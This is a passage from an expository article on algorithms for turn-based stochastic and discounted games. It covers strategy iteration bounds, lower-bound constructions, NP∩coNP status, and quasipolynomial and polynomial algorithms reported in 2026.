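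J. van der Wal published a counterexample to simultaneous switching in 1978, for games with simultaneous moves. Anne Condon showed in 1993 that it can also fail in turn-based games. Symmetric strategy improvement, a 2015 method by Sven Schewe, Ashutosh Trivedi and Thomas Varghese, still updates both strategies in every round, but each player makes only those improving switches that also belong to an optimal counter-strategy against the opponent's current strategy.

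### How many rounds strategy iteration needs

The method can take at least as many rounds as there are states. For example, a game might have ten states in a row that lead to a place where all costs are zero, with γ = 1/2. In each of the ten states, player 1 can stay or move one state forward, and both cost 1. If player 1 starts by staying everywhere, each state has value 2. Moving forward is then an improvement only in the last state, where it lowers the total cost to 1. In the state before that, moving has a total cost of 1 + ½ × 2 = 2, the same as staying. Once the last state's value drops to 1, moving becomes an improvement in the state before it. The improvement spreads back one state per round, so the method needs ten rounds of switches and one more to confirm the result.

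Hansen and colleagues prove an upper bound for a game with n states and m actions in total. Strategy iteration stops after at most

(m + 1)(1 + log(n²/(1 − γ)))

rounds, where the logarithm has base 1/γ. This is O((m/(1 − γ)) log(n/(1 − γ))), which means that the number of rounds is at most a constant times that expression. For the running example, n = 2, m = 4 and γ = 1/2, so the bound is 5 × (1 + 3) = 20 rounds. The method needed two.

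The idea of the proof is that each strategy of player 1 contains an action that the method soon abandons for good.

First, the values approach v* at least as fast as in value iteration. If vπ is the value vector of one round, the next value vector is at most Tvπ, so the largest difference from v* is multiplied by at most γ in each round. In the running example, T maps (8, 20/3) to (13/3, 20/3), while strategy iteration goes to (4, 6).

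Next, measure all modified costs under an optimal profile. Player 1's actions then have modified costs of at least 0, and player 2's have modified costs of at most 0. Let a be the action with the largest modified cost among those in the current profile, and call this cost d. If d is 0, the current values are already v*. Otherwise a belongs to player 1, and two facts connect d to the excess, the difference between the current values and v*:

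- The excess, added up over all states, is at most nd/(1 − γ), because every action in the profile has a modified cost of at most d and the entries of the inverse matrix add up to n/(1 − γ).
- Whenever a later profile still uses a, the excess in a's state is at least d. Playing a costs c(a) + γ p(a)·v* = v*(s(a)) + d even if play is optimal afterwards, and the later profile can't do better than that.

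After k more rounds, every state's excess is at most γᵏnd/(1 − γ). Within log(n²/(1 − γ)) rounds, this bound falls below d, and from then on the method never uses a. Each block of that many rounds therefore eliminates at least one of the m actions, so there are at most m blocks.

The proof gives a slightly sharper bound if it uses the largest excess instead of the sum. Each row of the inverse matrix adds up to 1/(1 − γ), so the largest excess is at most d/(1 − γ), and a disappears after about log(1/(1 − γ)) rounds. The logarithm then no longer depends on the number of states.

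In the game where each player has ten states with three actions each, player 1 has 59,049 strategies. With γ = 0.9, the bound of Hansen and colleagues is about 4,860 rounds, and the sharper bound is about 1,390. With γ = 0.99, the first bound is about 64,400 rounds, which is more than the number of strategies, and the sharper bound is about 28,000.

An algorithm is strongly polynomial if its number of arithmetic steps is at most polynomial in the number of states and actions, however long the numbers in the input are. Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for a fixed γ, and it was the first algorithm shown to be so for two-player games. Step 1 of each round is also strongly polynomial, because finding player 2's reply means solving a Markov decision process, which policy iteration does within the same number of rounds. Michael Littman had earlier shown that value iteration solves these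 games in polynomial time for a fixed γ, but its number of steps depends on the length of the input numbers. For Markov decision processes, the new bound also improved on Yinyu Ye's earlier one by a factor of n.

### When γ is part of the input

The bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ), which can be very large even if γ is short to write down. For instance, γ = 1 − 1/2²⁰ has only 20 binary digits, but 1/(1 − γ) is more than a million. Each extra digit can double the bound. The bound is therefore not polynomial in the length of the input, which includes γ.

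Strategy iteration does not always do better. Oliver Friedmann showed in 2009 that it can take exponentially many rounds on parity games, and Hansen and colleagues explain that the same is true of turn-based stochastic games when γ is part of the input. John Fearnley then built on Friedmann's work to prove an exponential lower bound for policy iteration, with only one player, as Post and Ye describe. In both constructions, some of the strategy's choices represent the digits of a binary counter, and the method's switches make the counter go through every number. With 30 digits, that takes more than a billion rounds.

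The running time depends on which improving actions the player switches. Instead of switching in every state, the player can make one switch per round. Dantzig's rule picks the switch with the most negative modified cost, which corresponds to a step of the simplex method for linear programmes. Post and Ye proved that this is strongly polynomial for one-player games without chance, whatever γ is. For two-player discounted games without chance, *A Common Exponential Lower Bound for Dantzig and Modified Simplex* (2026) proves an exponential lower bound for Dantzig's rule and a variant of it. Friedmann, Hansen and Zwick extended Fearnley's techniques to prove lower bounds for randomised simplex rules that are larger than any polynomial but smaller than exponential.

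Such bad cases rely on carefully chosen numbers. In smoothed analysis, an opponent chooses the game, but its numbers are then changed slightly at random before the algorithm runs. Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, report that Loff and Skomra proved polynomial smoothed bounds for policy iteration on some two-player games without chance. Later algorithms have such bounds for all discounted and mean-payoff games without chance.

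### Why a profile is harder to find than a reply

An optimal counter-strategy to a fixed strategy is the solution of a linear programme. Polynomial algorithms for linear programming have existed since Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method, but their number of arithmetic steps can grow with the length of the numbers. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls such algorithms weakly polynomial. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Its number of steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints, so finding an optimal counter-strategy does not take more steps as γ approaches 1.

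This makes each round of strategy iteration faster in theory, but it doesn't reduce the number of rounds. It would be better to write the whole game as one linear programme, with the constraints v(i) ≤ c(a) + γ p(a)·v for player 1's actions and v(i) ≥ c(a) + γ p(a)·v for player 2's. The game value v* satisfies all of these constraints, but it is neither the largest nor the smallest vector that does, so we need an objective that singles it out.

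Maximising the sum of player 1's entries minus the sum of player 2's entries can give the wrong values. In the running example, this maximises v(1) − v(2) and gives the correct vector, (4, 6). Suppose instead that there are three copies of state 1 and one state 2, and that gambling returns play to the first copy. The correct values are 4 for each copy and 6 for state 2, so the objective is 12 − 6 = 6. But raising v(2) by 1 allows each copy's value to rise by ½, which adds 1.5 to the objective and subtracts only 1. The optimum therefore has v(2) = 14 and a value of 8 for each copy, where the constraint for "stay" prevents any further increase, and the objective is 24 − 14 = 10.

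Giving v(2) a weight of 2 fixes this example. Every game has weights that work, but they depend on which actions are optimal, which is what we are trying to find. Hansen and colleagues wrote that no short linear programme for these games was known, and cited Condon's work as showing that natural attempts fail. Ye's proof of his bound for Markov decision processes relied heavily on linear programming, so they had to replace those steps with direct arguments about the game.

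### Short proofs of the answer

Before 2026, the known complexity results placed these games in an unusual position, because the question of whether v*(i) is at least some number t was known to belong to both NP and coNP. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that is easy to check, and coNP contains those for which every "no" has one. For this question, an optimal profile serves as the proof in both cases. Anyone can compute its value vector, check the profile with the modified-cost test, and compare entry i with t.

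Condon proved that the decision problem for simple stochastic games is in both NP and coNP. In these games, which have no costs, one player tries to reach a target state, the other tries to prevent it, and chance determines the move at some states. Chatterjee, Meggendorfer and colleagues describe them as one of the rare combinatorial problems in both classes for which the existence of a polynomial algorithm was a major open question. Most problems known to be in both classes turned out to have polynomial algorithms. A problem in both classes is unlikely to be NP-complete, because NP and coNP would then be equal, which few researchers expect.

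Andersson and Miltersen showed in 2009 that a polynomial algorithm for finding an optimal profile in simple stochastic games would give one for turn-based discounted games with γ in the input and for turn-based mean-payoff games with chance moves. A polynomial algorithm for either of those would also give one for simple stochastic games.

When the players move simultaneously, the value can be irrational, so even writing down the exact answer is a problem. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* reports that computing exact optimal strategies is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number, which had no known polynomial-time algorithm. Approximating the values is easier. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) shows that near-optimal strategies with short descriptions exist, and gives bounds for checking a proposed strategy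 in polynomial time.

### Quasipolynomial algorithms

For a long time, the best bounds in terms of the number of states alone were subexponential and came from randomized algorithms, such as Walter Ludwig's. *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (2026) calls Feodorov and Haslebacher's 2026 algorithm the first deterministic subexponential algorithm for simple stochastic games.

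OpenAI went much further on 5 October 2026. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026) state in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* that OpenAI's algorithm applies to every turn-based mean-payoff game with chance moves, integer rewards and rational probabilities. It finds the states whose value is at least 0 in at most 2^(O((log L)²)) single-digit operations, where L is the length of the input. A running time of this form is called quasipolynomial. For an input of a million digits, (log₂ L)² is about 400, whereas the exponent for an exponential algorithm would be of the order of a million.

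An algorithm that finds the states with a value of at least 0 can be used to find all the values. Subtracting t from every reward lowers the average by t, so the algorithm can also decide which states have a value of at least t, and a binary search over t finds each value. By the equivalence of Andersson and Miltersen, discounted games also have a quasipolynomial algorithm, even if γ is part of the input. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) groups the paper with similar results for parity games and for mean-payoff games without chance.

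Soleymani and Farina found a quasipolynomial algorithm at about the same time with a different method. It finds the fixed point of any map that brings points closer together, with distance measured by the largest difference between entries. The Shapley operator T is such a map, and its fixed point is v*. Applying T repeatedly takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(1 − γ), so they instead narrow down where the fixed point can be.

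In one dimension, this is easy. If the map takes x to something larger, the fixed point is above x, and if it takes x to something smaller, the fixed point is below x, so bisection halves the interval at each step. With two or more states, an entry can move away from its value at the fixed point. In the running example, T maps the guess (3.9, 2) to (2, 4.475), so the first entry falls even though v*(1) = 4. Only the entry with the largest error is certain to move in the right direction, because applying the map shrinks its error from e to at most γe. But we don't know which entry that is.

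Soleymani and Farina start with a cube that contains the fixed point. In each round, for each coordinate, they push one of the two opposite faces inwards by an eighth of the side length. Each round therefore multiplies the side length by 7/8, so 104 rounds reduce it from 1 to less than a millionth, whatever γ is. The difficult part is choosing which face to push so that the fixed point stays inside. Pushing a face excludes the fixed point only if the point is within an eighth of the side length of that face.

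To detect this, the algorithm splits the coordinates into two halves according to the side lengths of a search box. It solves a smaller fixed-point problem for each half, with the other half fixed at the centre of the box. The result identifies the right face only if the fixed point is extremely close to a face. The algorithm then boosts these weak answers by taking a majority vote over many of them, which makes the answer reliable when the fixed point is within an eighth of the side length of a face.

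For n states and an error of at most ε, the number of steps is at most

(log(1/((1 − γ)ε)))^(C log² n)

for some constant C. What matters is that 1/(1 − γ) appears only inside a logarithm, so 20 more digits in γ add only 20 to the base.

As with value iteration, an approximation of v* gives an exactly optimal profile once its error is small enough compared with the smallest nonzero modified cost. When the costs, the probabilities and γ are rational, the entries of v* are fractions whose length is at most polynomial in the input length. Every nonzero modified cost is then at least 1/2^q for some q polynomial in the input length, so an approximation with a few more than q correct digits is enough.

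The method also applies to Shapley's general games, where the players move simultaneously. It approximates the value vector of these games in quasipolynomial time, and one can't expect more than an approximation when the values are irrational.

### Games with few random states

Lu and colleagues treat chance as a third kind of state, alongside the two players' states. The running example has one such random state, which decides where a gamble leads. For a game of size N with k random states, their algorithm computes the exact values and an optimal profile in N^(O(2ᵏ)) steps. For fixed k, the algorithm is strongly polynomial. The costs and probabilities can be arbitrary real numbers, and the number of steps does not depend on them or on γ.

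The case k = 0 is a game with no chance moves. The algorithm keeps a strategy for each player and computes what each strategy guarantees. The game value lies between the two guarantees. A fixed-point computation centred halfway between them then produces new actions for both players, and each player adopts these only in states where they improve the old guarantee. Both players switch at once, but neither guarantee gets worse, so the method can't cycle. Lu and colleagues prove that the largest gap between the guarantees at least halves in every round.

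With halving alone, the number of rounds would depend on the size of the costs. But the value of any profile in such a game is a short sum of costs, each multiplied by a factor that depends on γ. Lu and colleagues use this to show that every possible gap lies in one of a limited number of ranges. Only a bounded number of halvings fit in each range, so the number of rounds is polynomial whatever the costs are.

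To handle a random state, the algorithm replaces it with an end state of unknown value x. This leaves a game with one random state fewer, whose solver can run with x left as a symbol. When the result of a comparison depends on x, as with 2x + 1 and 5, the algorithm needs to know whether the true value is above or below 2. To find out, it sets x = 2, solves the smaller game and checks whether the random state's average is higher or lower than 2. If it is higher, the true value is above 2. Since every comparison may need a complete run of the smaller solver, each random state roughly squares the running time, which is where the 2ᵏ comes from.

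For mean-payoff games, the algorithm chooses a discount factor close enough to 1 that an optimal profile of the discounted game is Blackwell optimal, then solves that game. This works only because the number of steps does not depend on the discount factor. Earlier algorithms for a fixed number of random states were pseudo-polynomial, meaning their running time was polynomial in the size of the costs rather than in their number of digits. Such an algorithm could take a million times as long with a cost of one million, which has only seven digits, as with a cost of 1.

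### A polynomial algorithm for the general game

A polynomial algorithm for the general turn-based game was known by the end of November 2026. On 28 November, Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, listed one among the month's advances, alongside OpenAI's algorithm for linear programming.

A result in Lu and colleagues' paper leads to such an algorithm. The paper adapts a construction from OpenAI's linear programming preprint to find approximate fixed points. For a map that never moves two points further apart, again measured by the largest difference between entries, the method finds a point that the map moves by at most 1/2^q, in time polynomial in the number of entries and in q. For a contraction, it also gets within 1/2^q of the fixed point, in time polynomial in q and in the number of digits of 1 − γ.

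Soleymani and Farina pointed out that a polynomial algorithm for this problem would settle the complexity of simple stochastic games. For a discounted game, the steps are the same as in the quasipolynomial method. Every entry of v* lies between −M/(1 − γ) and M/(1 − γ), where M is the largest absolute cost, so we can rescale T to a map from a cube to itself. We then find its fixed point to polynomially many digits, choose the best action in each state and check the profile with the modified-cost test.

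The construction relies on only one fact about each guess, that the entry with the largest error moves in the right direction. It treats guesses as prices in a market. A very large pool of imaginary traders, which the algorithm stores in compressed form, bets on where a few entries of the fixed point lie. In each round, the algorithm chooses prices that balance the traders' bets, weighted by their wealth, and then pays those who were right. The final prices must be correct, because otherwise the traders with correct beliefs would end up with more than all the traders had at the start, and total wealth never grows.

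The number of rounds in this market is on the order of n⁶⁰ times a logarithmic factor. With n = 2 states, n⁶⁰ is about 10¹⁸, so the bound is no guide to solving a game in practice. Strategy iteration solves the two-state example in two rounds.

The algorithm's running time grows with the number of digits in the input, so it is not strongly polynomial. Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial if γ is fixed, and Lu and colleagues' algorithm is strongly polynomial if the number of random states is fixed. Neither result covers games where γ can be arbitrarily close to 1 and the number of random states is unlimited.
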